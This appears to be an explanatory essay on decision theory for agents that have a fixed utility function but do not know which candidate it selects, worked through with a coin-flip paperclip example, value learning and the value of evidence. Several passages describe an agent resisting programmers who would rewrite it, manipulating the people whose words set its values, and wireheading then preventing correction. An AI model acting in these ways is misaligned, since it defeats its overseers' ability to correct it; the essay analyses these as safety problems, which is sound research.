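# Agents with a fixed utility function they do not yet know

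## The coin-flip agent and the ideas needed to describe it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In the standard model, the agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the act with the highest average utility, given those probabilities. Normally the agent knows what it wants and is unsure only about what the world is like. Some agents seem to be exceptions because they have a fixed utility function but do not know what to pursue, which depends on a fact they have not observed. AI safety researchers became interested in such agents because nobody knows how to write human values as code, and an agent that could find out its own goal might make that unnecessary.

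The simplest example comes from a February 2015 online discussion of a design for an AI that must build a second AI to serve a utility function it does not yet know. One participant could not see why this ignorance would make the agent behave unusually. If the agent has no motive to maximise paperclips now (this literature's stock example of an arbitrary goal), the participant asked, why should it care that it will have one later? It would seem to need a recursive function that rewards it for maximising its utility in the abstract. The reply was that the agent's function is stable, but the agent does not yet know what it is. For instance, the function could be to maximise paperclips if a certain coin landed heads and to minimise them otherwise, while the agent has no information about the coin.

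The doubter's concern does apply to a different case, in which the agent's utility function itself can change. Suppose an agent wants more paperclips today and knows that its programmers will toss a coin tonight and, on tails, rewrite it to want fewer. That rewrite would be very bad by its current utility function, so the agent has reason to make paperclips while it can, hide them, or stop the programmers. The doubter compared an agent whose function will change to a chess player who gets one move against its own future selves, and the comparison fits this agent.

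The coin-flip agent has no such opponent, because its coin has already landed. If the coin landed tails, paperclips are already bad by the agent's utility function, and they will still be bad when it learns the result tomorrow. It will then want the same thing as today and know more about how to get it. So the agent can care about what it will discover for the same reason a traveller cares about what a map will show, without any recursion.

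### Worlds, utilities and averages

To put numbers on this, start with worlds. A world is a complete way things could be, including everything the agent does and everything that follows. A utility function gives each world a number. Suppose the agent has a machine that it can use once, either to make 100 paperclips or to destroy 100, and suppose nothing else matters. Then only four kinds of world need telling apart:

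| Act | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Expected utility if P(heads) = 0.5 | Expected utility if P(heads) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 100 clips | +100 | −100 | 0 | +60 |
| Destroy 100 clips | −100 | +100 | 0 | −60 |

The heads column gives the utilities of an agent that simply wants more paperclips, and the tails column gives those of an agent that simply wants fewer. These are the two candidate functions, and the selecting fact, how the coin landed, determines which one applies. The coin-flip agent's own utility function is both columns together, a single rule that covers all four cells. The next section covers the meta-utility function, the general recipe for building such a rule.

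The last two columns hold expected utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of the worlds it might lead to, with each world weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(world | act) × U(world)

The expected utility of making clips is P(heads) × 100 + P(tails) × (−100). With a fair coin and no other information, making clips and destroying them both have an expected utility of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the probability of heads is 0.8, making clips has an expected utility of 80 − 20 = 60 and destroying them has −60, so the agent makes clips.

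Standard theory allows the utility function to depend on the coin, because the result of the flip can be part of an outcome. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines outcomes as whatever the agent has preferences over. The axioms of rational preference restrict how those preferences fit together, but not what they are about. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, but "100 more clips, and the coin was heads" can serve as an outcome just as "100 more clips" can. According to the textbook, anyone who accepts all the axioms must also accept what follows from them, including the rule of maximising expected utility.

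The same textbook remarks that if an agent does not prefer any outcome to any other, it does not matter what the agent does. The coin-flip agent has strong preferences between outcomes, since the best cell in the table is 200 higher than the worst. The two zeros in the table show that it is indifferent between its two acts at even odds, but this is because it cannot tell which act leads to the better outcome.

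We can still ask what the agent *should* do in two senses, in light of its information or in light of all the facts. Wolfgang Schwarz separates them in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with a well-known puzzle about miners. Floodwater is rising towards ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, and blocking the wrong one drowns all ten. If the rescuers block neither, the water divides and only the shortest miner drowns. Someone who knew where the miners were would never leave both shafts open. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. Schwarz takes decision theory to be about what an agent should do in light of its information.

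He then points to a similar ambiguity about goals. Many philosophers would deny that it is better to let one person die than to run a high risk of ten deaths, so if there are correct values, a person can be at odds with them as well as with the facts. For most agents these are two separate ways of going wrong. The coin-flip agent is odd because they coincide. Once it learns how the coin landed, it knows both the relevant fact and what is worth pursuing.

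### Evidence

An agent that learns something should revise its probabilities, and the standard way to do so is conditionalisation: the new probability of a hypothesis is the old probability of that hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes' rule is the formula for working this out. Suppose a witness saw the coin and reports correctly four times out of five, whichever way it landed. The witness reports heads. Then

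P(heads | report) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

and the agent moves from the third column of figures in the table to the fourth. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, also reports heads. The same calculation starting from 0.8 gives 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94, and the expected utility of making clips rises to about 88. If the second witness had reported tails instead, the two reports would have cancelled and the agent would be back at even odds.

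The agent's attitude to paperclips shifts because its beliefs about the coin change. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two layers of utility. An intrinsic utility function assigns values to combinations of the things the agent ultimately cares about. Here the combinations are the four cells of the table, and evidence does not change their values. Everything else gets its utility by averaging over those combinations using the agent's current probabilities, a principle due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. "There are 100 more paperclips" is true in one heads cell and one tails cell, so its utility is 0 before the first witness speaks, 60 afterwards, and about 88 after the second. Updating on evidence about which candidate utility function is correct is known in the literature as *value learning*.

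### Bostrom's sealed envelope

The coin-flip case is simple because the agent knows both candidate utility functions, and each is the negative of the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a less simple case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone writes a description of a set of values on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope. They then build an agent with human-level general intelligence that has not read the paper, and give it one final goal, meaning a goal it seeks for its own sake. That goal is to realise the values described on the paper as fully as it can.

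The agent can still form hypotheses about the text and give them probabilities, drawing on other things people have written and on how people generally behave. In Bostrom's example, the note is more likely to be about reducing injustice and needless suffering, or about maximising returns to shareholders, than about covering all lakes with plastic shopping bags. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) says the agent keeps one fixed goal while its guesses about that goal, and its confidence in them, change as it learns about Bostrom and tries to work out what he might have written.

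The envelope example adds two features to the coin-flip example. The more important is that the agent is not given a list of candidate utility functions. It has to think of the possibilities itself, and a sensible agent will reserve some probability for ones it has not thought of. This is much harder than weighing heads against tails, because an agent cannot raise the probability of the right hypothesis if it has never considered it, however much evidence it gets.

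The other addition is that almost any fact about the author can now count as evidence. Say the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 that the note is about reducing suffering, 0.3 that it is about shareholder returns, and 0.1 spread over everything else. It then learns that the author runs an investment fund. Suppose this is four times as likely if the note is about returns as it is on any other hypothesis. Multiplying 0.3 by four gives 1.2, and the rest stays at 0.7, so the probability of the shareholder note rises to 1.2 / 1.9, or about 0.63, and that of the suffering note falls to about 0.32. Learning the author's job has changed the agent's view of what it ought to do.

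People do much the same all the time. In her notes *Superintelligence 21*, written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace compares the agent to someone who wants to help a friend but does not know what the friend needs. The helper cannot yet spell out the aim, but it is definite enough to act on. They follow their best guess while trying to learn more about the friend's situation.

### What the examples leave open

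The coin's two candidate utility functions fit into one table, but the many candidates for what the envelope contains may not. Grace describes the value-learning agent as having one set of probabilities over possible worlds and another over the correct values given each world, so several candidates may remain possible even when a world is completely described. In the formal version of Bostrom's proposal, as Petersen explains it, the agent might be 3% confident in one utility function and 17% confident in another, and it scores worlds by the weighted average of all the candidates. This requires a consistency check and a way to compare the candidates' units. A hundred clips more and a hundred clips fewer are on the same scale, but nobody has said how much relief of suffering balances a dollar of shareholder returns.

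The coin-flip agent's uncertainty may not show in its conduct. Once the first witness has spoken, the agent makes clips, as a plain paperclip maximiser would, and an observer who saw only that act could not tell them apart. Bostrom hoped that the envelope goal would affect conduct more. In Petersen's summary, an agent with that goal would have little incentive to harm people along the way, since it would think it fairly probable that harming them violated whatever was on the paper. That depends heavily on which candidate goals the agent considers plausible. An agent nearly certain that the note was about shopping bags would get no such restraint from its uncertainty.

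An agent that learns by interacting with people might interfere with them, but Grace gives a reason for optimism. Suppose the owner of an AI keeps commenting that certain actions are "friendly". An AI that gets its reward from hearing the word has a reason to trick the owner into saying it more often. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about, and tricking the owner would make the clue less informative. Similarly, if the agent bribes the witness to the coin flip to report heads regardless of the result, the report is equally likely on heads and on tails, so by Bayes' rule the probability of heads does not change.

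But this works only if the agent believes that the hidden thing doesn't depend on the owner's words. If the owner's words determine which candidate is correct, changing the words changes the correct candidate, and an agent may well prefer one that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, finds that learning future values conflicts with following current ones, which gives agents a motive to manipulate the process that selects their values. He works out the conditions under which this is a problem for some types of agent, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

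Finally, one can doubt that the coin-flip agent is uncertain about its values at all. Someone who has bet 100 dollars on a coin flip and doesn't know whether they won faces the same kind of table, but we would still say they know what they want. Petersen argues more generally that a system can learn a goal only by correcting it against some further standard, which then looks like the real final goal. On that view, the envelope agent's final goal was the instruction about the envelope, which it knew all along, rather than any of the candidates.

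People who are unsure what matters in life do not usually seem to be in the bettor's position, and they may have no such instruction to fall back on. London and Mohseni (2025) start from this sort of case in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They observe that the usual guarantees about the worth of acquiring information assume an agent with fixed options and settled values, whereas real people, institutions and machines are often uncertain about the nature and scope of their options and values. They extend Jeffrey's framework so that an agent can refine its values as well as its beliefs, and prove that under broad conditions pausing to do so has strictly positive expected utility. The coin-flip agent does not need this extension, because it only has to find out how a coin landed.

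## How one fixed function can contain several candidates

The coin-flip agent needs one rule that scores every world, whichever way the coin landed there. Let u(w) be the number of extra paperclips in world w, with destroyed clips counting as negative. Then the rule is

U(w) = u(w) if the coin landed heads in w

U(w) = −u(w) if the coin landed tails in w

The utility U(w) of a world w is its clip count u(w) if the coin in that world landed heads, and −u(w) if it landed tails. A tails world with 100 clips destroyed has u(w) = −100, so U(w) = +100. The agent can have this whole function without knowing how its own coin landed, just as a teacher can have a complete marking scheme before seeing any answers.

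U is a meta-utility function, a single fixed function over worlds that evaluates each world with the candidate selected in that world. Like u, U takes a world and returns a number, so it is not a preference about preferences, despite the "meta".

### More than two candidates

The two-line rule works because each world picks out exactly one candidate. A more general recipe replaces "if" with weights:

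U(w) = Σ u(w) × P(C(u) | w), summing over every candidate u

Here C(u) is the statement that u is the correct candidate, and the correctness probability P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct given that w is the actual world. In the coin case, u has weight 1 in heads worlds and 0 in tails worlds, and −u has the reverse. For the tails world with 100 clips destroyed, the sum is (−100 × 0) + (100 × 1) = 100, as before.

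*Value loading* gives Daniel Dewey's example of an AI that completely trusts its programmers. One candidate ranks giving people cake above giving them death. The probability that this candidate is correct is 1 in worlds where the programmers have said that cake is better and 0 in worlds where they have said the opposite. A follow-up post, *Cake, or death!*, describes a less trusting AI. In a world where every programmer it asks agrees that murder is bad, it is 99% certain that "murder is bad" is the correct morality, which leaves 1% for other candidates in the same world.

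To choose an act, the agent averages U over worlds in the usual way:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | e, a) × U(w)

where e is the evidence it has so far and a is the act. Very little of this is specific to value learning. Working out what the world is like from evidence is, as Dewey points out, a classic and well-studied AI problem. The parts he considers new are how to represent all the candidate functions, what "correct" should mean (true, or believed by humans?), how to set the correctness probabilities, and how to add the candidates together. The formula has a slot for each answer and supplies none of them.

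An early commenter on *Value loading* noticed that the sum over candidates depends only on w, and correctly concluded that it is "really just a complicatedly-written utility function". For a given world, each u(w) and each correctness probability is a number, so U(w) is a number too. That number does not depend on the date or on what the agent knows.

The commenter thought this was a mistake and suggested using P(C(u) | w, e) so that the agent could gain evidence about its utility function. But a world includes everything that happens in it, including any evidence the agent receives, so adding e changes nothing. The evidence already changes P(w | e, a), just as the witness's report changed the coin-flip agent's probabilities without changing any U(w).

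The same commenter also objected to the weights P(w | e, a). An agent that uses them looks a lot like a follower of evidential decision theory, which favours acts that would be good news. If a disease left people unable to punch themselves in the face, such an agent would want to punch itself in the face, because success would make it less likely that it had the disease. Decision theorists do dispute this, but the dispute is about how to weigh worlds and would also arise for a plain paperclip maximiser. The coin-flip agent avoids the problem only because its choice of act is no evidence about how the coin landed.

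### An "uncertain utility function"

AI safety researchers call this set-up "moral uncertainty". *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term to an agent with an "uncertain utility function", which takes different values in different subsets of possible worlds. In its example, eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where he did not. The agent therefore has a motive to investigate political history, though it will never be absolutely sure of the answer.

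Who shot Kennedy has no bearing on how good cake is. The example shows that the selecting fact need not be a reason for anything, as long as it differs between worlds.

The agent has a reason to investigate only if it has an alternative to cake. Suppose it can have pie instead, worth €9 in every world. If p is its probability that Oswald did it, cake has an expected utility of 8p + 10(1 − p), which is more than 9 only when p is below one half. An agent 90% sure of Oswald's guilt values cake at 8.2 and takes the pie, but convincing evidence of his innocence would make it switch to cake. If cake were the only option, the agent would eat it whatever the archives showed, so searching them would not change its choice.

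Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ideal target* uses that term for what such an agent is trying to find. If chocolate is worth €8 where the sky is blue and €5 where it is not, its value in the ideal target is €8, because the sky is blue. An agent that had never been outdoors and thought the sky equally likely to be blue or not would use €6.50 in its calculations, but the value in the ideal target would still be €8. Yudkowsky defines the ideal target both as the function's value in the actual world and as its expected value after updating on all accessible evidence. The two definitions agree as long as the evidence can settle the fact that selects among the candidates. Arbital requires that some conceivable observation could resolve the uncertainty, which excludes cases like a coin flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed.

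Philosophers generally use "moral uncertainty" to mean doubt that can remain even when all the relevant empirical facts are known. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of someone who knows those facts but could still be unsure whether it is right to kill an animal. The cake-eater's uncertainty is different because it would end once the agent had all the facts about Kennedy.

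### Worlds, histories and evidence

The recipe has several versions, which differ in what the correctness probabilities depend on. Dewey's 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*, came first. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions and scores complete interaction histories, meaning everything it observes and does from beginning to end, including what is still to come. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online commentary on the paper, describes how it chooses. The agent goes through every possible future history, and weighs each one by how likely its act is to bring that history about. It scores the history using the probabilities that the candidates would have if that history came to pass:

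U(h) = Σ u(h) × P(C(u) | h)

The commentary makes the same point about histories that the commenter on *Value loading* made about worlds. If utility is already a function of the history, using the history to change the utility function "just gives you back a utility function".

The commentary's example is a drone delivering a sandwich. We can say that the drone is unsure whether it wants to fly to the customer's home or office, and will update its utility function when it learns where they are. Or we can say that it wants to get the sandwich to the customer but doesn't know where they are. Both descriptions fit the same U and the same flight path. By the commentary's own account, the first description is needlessly indirect for a sandwich. That description is more natural when people can state the overall aim only by pointing to whatever determines it.

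Bostrom's version, which Petersen sets out in symbols, again uses possible worlds. Bostrom calls the test for correctness a *value criterion*, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u meets this criterion in world w. The text in the sealed envelope is one such criterion. *Superintelligence 21* lists more ambitious ones. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the values that a particular simulated human would report if given a great deal of computing power and the ability to copy themselves. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" proposal has the AI defer to the values of another AI elsewhere in the universe.

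Whichever criterion the designers choose, the agent has it from the start, like the instruction about the envelope. Petersen objects that this moves much of the difficulty into the criterion, which somebody still has to specify in enough detail for a machine to use. He also quotes Bostrom's admission that the scheme is "wildly computationally intractable".

Worlds contain facts that histories leave out. If an agent's camera shows a mountain of paperclips, the mountain may be real, or a photograph may be taped over the lens. A function over worlds can score these two worlds differently. A function over histories can do so only if the history contains a clue, such as the agent having taped the photograph there itself.

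A third version, which *Cake, or death!* describes as the initial formulation of value loading, uses P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the act under consideration. It does not use worlds or complete histories. In one possible outcome, the coin landed tails, the witness wrongly reported heads, and the agent made 100 clips. The three versions score this outcome as follows.

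| Correctness probability depends on | Score before the witness speaks | Score after the witness reports heads |
|---|---|---|
| The world | −100 | −100 |
| The complete history | +60 | +60 |
| The evidence so far | 0 | +60 |

The scores in the first two rows differ because the history includes only the report, not the coin. Given the report, the coin is 80% likely to have landed heads, so the history scores 80 − 20 = 60. The agent that scores worlds instead averages over its beliefs about the coin. After the report, its expected utility for making clips is also 60, so the two agents make the same choice.

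In the last row, the score of the same outcome changes when the witness speaks. An agent built this way has a new function over worlds each time its evidence changes, so it has no fixed one. Before the report, it is indifferent between making and destroying clips in every world. Petersen could be read as describing this kind of agent when he says that Bostrom's learner uses a weighted average of the candidates as its current utility estimate. But the formula he gives conditions on the world.

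### Why the agent keeps its function

Suppose the agent will see the coin tomorrow and can then press a button 100 times, with each press making or destroying one clip. If it keeps U, it will make 100 clips in a heads world and destroy 100 in a tails world. Both are worth +100, so keeping U has an expected utility of 100.

The agent could instead rewrite itself today to follow u alone. The rewritten agent would make 100 clips however the coin landed. By the present agent's function, this is worth

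0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0

Rewriting itself to follow −u is also worth 0. The rewritten agent would rate its 100 clips in a tails world highly, but the current agent makes the decision, and it scores that world at −100.

Good evidence that the coin landed heads makes the rewrite nearly as valuable as keeping U. After one heads report the rewrite is worth 60, and after two it is worth about 88, while keeping U is still worth 100. The two are equal only when the agent is certain of heads, which requires it to be very sure of its own perception. U and u are then the same in every world it still thinks possible, and it could delete the tails half of its function to save memory.

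This is a special case of a familiar argument. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* describes Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he now thinks would be bad. Following u alone is like taking a pill that is harmless if the coin landed heads and disastrous if it landed tails. The entry adds that an agent could want to keep its preferences but fail because it is too clumsy at modifying its own code.

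Bill Hibbard gave a formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. He proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt, Filan and colleagues strengthened this result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, every action affects the world and also sets the utility function the agent will use at the next step. They conclude that this freedom is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour and judges the resulting future by its current function. All optimal policies then leave the agent essentially unmodified, which matters to a designer who cannot choose which of them the agent ends up with.

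Their chess example shows what the second condition rules out. An agent is supposed to earn rewards by winning at chess, but a bug in the text interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. This is a perfect result under the new function, and the agent's only remaining task is to stop anyone from changing it back, but under the old function the agent has given up on winning.

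The argument applies to the coin-flip agent because U is an ordinary utility function, however many candidates went into it. But the argument also requires that what the agent observes next does not depend on its self-modifications, an assumption Everitt and colleagues consider reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection. The assumption fails if a stranger can read the agent's code and offers it something worth 150 by U, however the coin landed, for rewriting itself to follow u. By U, accepting is then worth 150 + 0 and refusing is worth 100, so the agent should take the deal.

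*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a more basic challenge by denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal will be worse at achieving it, but it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. This may well be right about the requirement to take the means to one's ends, but it has less force against an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility. Such an agent still uses U when it compares the acts available today, including rewriting itself, so it picks the act worth 100 over the act worth 0.

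### Changing functions, random choices and missing preferences

The coin-flip agent differs from an agent whose programmers will toss a coin tonight and, on tails, rewrite it to want fewer clips. If this second agent gets the same 100 button presses tomorrow, it will make 100 clips on heads and destroy 100 on tails, exactly as the coin-flip agent would, so nobody watching the button tomorrow could tell which agent it was. But the second agent's function today is u, and under u the expected value of its future conduct is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. If it stops the programmers, it can expect 100. It would therefore sacrifice up to 100 clips to prevent the rewrite, whereas the coin-flip agent would sacrifice nothing to avoid seeing the coin.

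These agents differ in whether the function each has today covers both results of the coin toss, not in whether the coin has landed. The programmers could have built an agent with a U whose selecting fact is tonight's toss. That agent already counts clips as bad in worlds where the toss comes up tails, so it has no objection to what it will do tomorrow. It might be able to rig the toss beforehand, though, and might want to if one candidate were easier to satisfy than the other. Armstrong makes a related distinction between agents that have a probability distribution over utility functions, for which he says the problem of manipulation can be fully solved, and more general agents whose values may not fit that form. If an agent's function really will change, designers can try to compensate the agent for whatever it stands to lose, which is the idea behind value-change indifference.

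An agent that picks its function at random is easy to mistake for this one. Such an agent might toss its own coin and adopt u or −u depending on the result. From then on it knows exactly what it wants. The original coin is irrelevant to it, and no witness could persuade it that it had picked the wrong function, because nothing in the world made either one correct. Measured by U, its 100 button presses are worth 0 on average, because its pick matches the original coin only half the time.

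Last, the coin-flip agent differs from an agent with incomplete preferences. At even odds, it is exactly indifferent between making 100 clips and destroying them, so a slight improvement to either option is enough to create a preference. If it learns that the coin was biased and had a 51% chance of heads, making the clips is worth +2 and destroying them −2, so it prefers to make them. An agent with a gap in its preferences may still have no preference between two options after one of them is slightly improved.

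In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes creating such gaps on purpose by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would compare two ways of spending a long run but have no preference between a long run and a short one. This lack of preference is not uncertainty that a further fact would resolve. Thornley proves that, given other conditions, an agent with these preferences maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely the different lengths are, and he argues that it would be both useful and possible to shut down.

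In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers objectives that are independent and cannot be reduced to one another, and warns in the subtitle that "your AGI should not have a utility function". A meta-utility function does reduce them, because it assigns each world a single number however many candidates it contains, which makes any two worlds comparable. If some human values cannot be traded off against each other, a meta-utility function misdescribes them, and adding more candidates will not fix that.

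## When not knowing the function changes behaviour

Uncertainty about its utility function changes an agent's behaviour mainly when the agent expects to learn something. If the coin-flip agent will never learn anything more about its coin, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of its utility function, where that function is the probability-weighted average of the two candidates. This is true even though the candidates disagree about every clip.

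### Acting on the average

To prove the first claim, split each world into the selecting fact θ (how the coin landed) and everything else, x (how many clips there are, and so on). The meta-utility function gives the world (x, θ) the score uθ(x), which is what the candidate selected by θ assigns to x. Suppose that the agent's act a makes no difference to θ and that x carries no information about θ. Then the probability of a world given the act is P(θ) × P(x | a), and

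EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) × P(θ) × uθ(x), summing over every x and θ

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) × ū(x), where ū(x) = Σ P(θ) × uθ(x)

The second line is the expected utility of the same act for an agent that is certain of the average function ū. So the two agents rank all acts in the same order. They also rank all longer plans in the same order, because nothing they will ever observe gives evidence about θ.

The assumption about x fails if someone has wired the clip machine to the coin, so that it makes 100 clips in a heads world and only 10 in a tails world. Suppose also that the agent can never count the clips. At even odds the average function is still zero everywhere, but running the machine is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, so the agent runs it. The agent gains without learning anything, because the machine makes more clips when clips are good than when they are bad.

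*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves a version of the result for machine learning. In the paper, a program watches an expert and tries to infer the expert's reward function, which gives a number to each state of the environment. The expert's behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so the program ends up with a probability for each. Its best policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) is the one that would be best if the mean reward function were the true one. This is because the policy and the environment determine how much time the program can expect to spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of those amounts, each multiplied by the state's reward. That sum is linear in the rewards, so averaging the totals over the reward functions gives the same answer as averaging the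 reward functions first.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts this theorem and concludes that pursuing the mean reward is always optimal when the reward function is uncertain. This holds for a policy that depends only on the current state, but such a policy cannot use anything the program later learns about the reward.

Now bias the coin slightly, so that P(heads) = 0.51, and give the agent two buttons, one that makes a clip and one that destroys a clip. The average function is

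0.51u − 0.49u = 0.02u

Each press of "make" is worth 0.02 and each press of "destroy" is worth −0.02, so the agent presses "make" all day. An agent certain that it wanted clips would do the same. It would score each press of "make" at 1 instead of 0.02, but multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change which acts score highest. The agent does not hedge by splitting its presses 51 to 49, because over 100 presses that would be worth (51 − 49) × 0.02 = 0.04, while pressing "make" every time is worth 2.

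If the agent can never learn the fact that selects its utility function, it will always act on the average function. Suppose the fact is the result of a quantum coin flip inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy both the box and the coin. Because the coin is quantum, nothing before the flip determined the result, so the agent couldn't discover it by studying the past. If whether the cake-eater values cake at €8 or €10 depended on this coin instead of on who shot Kennedy, it would always treat cake as worth €9 and have no reason to visit an archive.

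If the agent thinks u and −u are equally likely to be its utility function, its expected utility is zero in every world. It is therefore indifferent between making clips, destroying them, giving the machine away and letting someone dismantle it.

### What free evidence is worth

The equivalence fails once the agent can learn something before it acts. The central result is the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and usually expects to gain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a horse's probability of winning based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence.

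For the coin-flip agent, let each hypothesis H_i say which candidate is correct, along with anything else that matters, and let u_ij be the utility of act A_j if H_i is true. If the agent chooses without looking, it gets the value of the best single act:

max over j of Σ P(H_i) × u_ij, summing over i

Now suppose it can first make an observation with possible results E_1, E_2 and so on. After seeing E_k, it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and pick whichever act is then best. Define

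f(j, k) = Σ P(H_i) × P(E_k | H_i) × u_ij, summing over i

This is the contribution that act A_j makes to expected utility through the worlds in which the result is E_k. Then

value of looking first = Σ over k of (max over j of f(j, k))

value of not looking = max over j of (Σ over k of f(j, k))

The second line equals the earlier expression because, for each hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1. In the first line the agent can pick a different act for each result, while in the second it has to use one act for all of them. The agent could still pick that same act after every result, so the first line cannot be lower than the second.

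The two are equal exactly when at least one act is among the best for every result. Torsell's condition, that the whole set of best acts must be the same for each result, is slightly stricter than necessary.

With 100 presses and P(heads) = 0.51, an agent acting unaided has an expected utility of 2. If it first hears the witness, who reports correctly four times out of five, it makes clips after a heads report and destroys them after a tails report, which raises its expected utility to 60. An agent that is already 90% sure of heads has an expected utility of 80 unaided. A heads report would raise its confidence to about 97% and a tails report would lower it to about 69%. It would make clips in both cases, so hearing the witness would not raise its expected utility, even though it is still uncertain. Looking at the coin itself would raise it to 100.

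Good's theorem applies to this agent because the numbers u_ij stay the same as evidence comes in. The theorem does not cover the agent whose programmers may rewrite it tonight. That agent may prefer that its successor never find out how the machine works, because the successor might use the knowledge to destroy clips.

Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, proved the result before Good did, in a private note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. The preamble to the printed version, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), describes collecting evidence as a gamble with one's own expectation that is always worth taking if it is free. In 1931, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument that a bettor's total expected gain over a series of bets is at least as large with more information. She illustrates choosing by expected gain with a photographer deciding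 whether to travel to a country town for pictures that need fine weather. A forecast would be useful to the photographer only if some possible forecast would change the decision.

London and Mohseni, whose own theorem is about refining one's values, list two conditions for this one. The information must cost nothing, and the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states it is betting on. The second condition often fails when other people react. Two farmers might agree to share the loss if a storm hits one of their fields. If one of them first buys a reliable forecast and the other finds out, the deal may collapse, and both may have been better off ignorant.

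### Waiting and paying

Suppose the agent has 100 presses that it can use today or tomorrow, and that it will see the coin overnight. It values anything that happens tomorrow at d times what it would be worth today, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. We can also read d as the chance that the machine will still work in the morning. With P(heads) = 0.51,

value of acting now = 100 × 0.02 = 2

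value of waiting = 100 × d

So it waits whenever d is greater than 0.02. It would leave the machine alone overnight even if there were a 97% chance that it would break down. An agent certain that it wanted clips would not wait if d were below 1, because it would be giving up 100 for 100d.

The agent becomes less willing to wait as it grows more confident. If it assigns heads a probability p above one half, acting now is worth 100 × (2p − 1), and it waits only if d is greater than 2p − 1. That threshold is 0.8 for an agent that is 90% sure and 0.98 for one that is 99% sure.

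Waiting can be better even if the agent is not sure to see the coin. Let q be the chance that it sees the coin overnight, and let d be 0.9. If the coin stays hidden, the agent will press "make" tomorrow for an expected 2, so waiting is worth 0.9 × (100q + 2(1 − q)). This is more than 2 when q is above about 0.0023, or roughly one chance in 440. The threshold is so low because acting on a 51% guess is worth only 2, while acting after seeing the coin is worth 100.

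But the agent waits only because presses used today are not available tomorrow. If the machine allowed 100 presses a day and unused presses did not carry over, the agent would press "make" today for an expected 2 and act on the result of the coin toss tomorrow. Expecting to learn the result would not change what it did today. So uncertainty changes what the agent does now only if its actions now affect what it will learn or what it can do with that knowledge.

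The agent will also give up presses to get information. If looking at the coin uses up some of its 100 presses, it can give up 97 and still do better than if it hadn't looked, because three well-informed presses are worth 3 and a hundred poorly informed ones are worth 2. It would give up as many as 96 to hear the witness. It can also get the same information by asking a person who knows the answer.

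Economists studied a related kind of payment long before AI researchers did. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, treat early exploration as an investment that pays off in information: the more a decision maker invests at the start, the sooner the form of their utility function becomes clear. Consider someone dining at the same restaurant several nights running. The usual dish is worth 5 to them. A new one has a 40% chance of being worth 9 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, which averages 3.6. On their last night they should order the usual dish. With two nights left, they should try the new one, because they can order it again if they like it and go back to the usual dish if not. That is worth

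3.6 + (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5) = 10.2

whereas two usual dinners are worth 10. Here the diner learns by tasting, whereas the coin-flip agent could make clips for a year without learning anything about the coin.

In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) credits Cyert and DeGroot with introducing the theory and notes that it then received little attention. Houlding treats it as a generalisation of Bayesian decision theory to people whose preferences are uncertain at first. The coin-flip agent doesn't need this generalisation because Good's theorem already covers its case.

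### Keeping options open

Sometimes the agent cannot put off acting. Suppose it has wire that will rust overnight. Today it can make either 100 permanent clips or 90 clips with a self-destruct switch. It will see the coin tomorrow, and only the final number of clips matters. The permanent clips have an expected value of 100 × 0.02 = 2. The clips with the switch are worth 90 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, because the agent can destroy them if it sees tails. Their expected value is 0.51 × 90 = 45.9.

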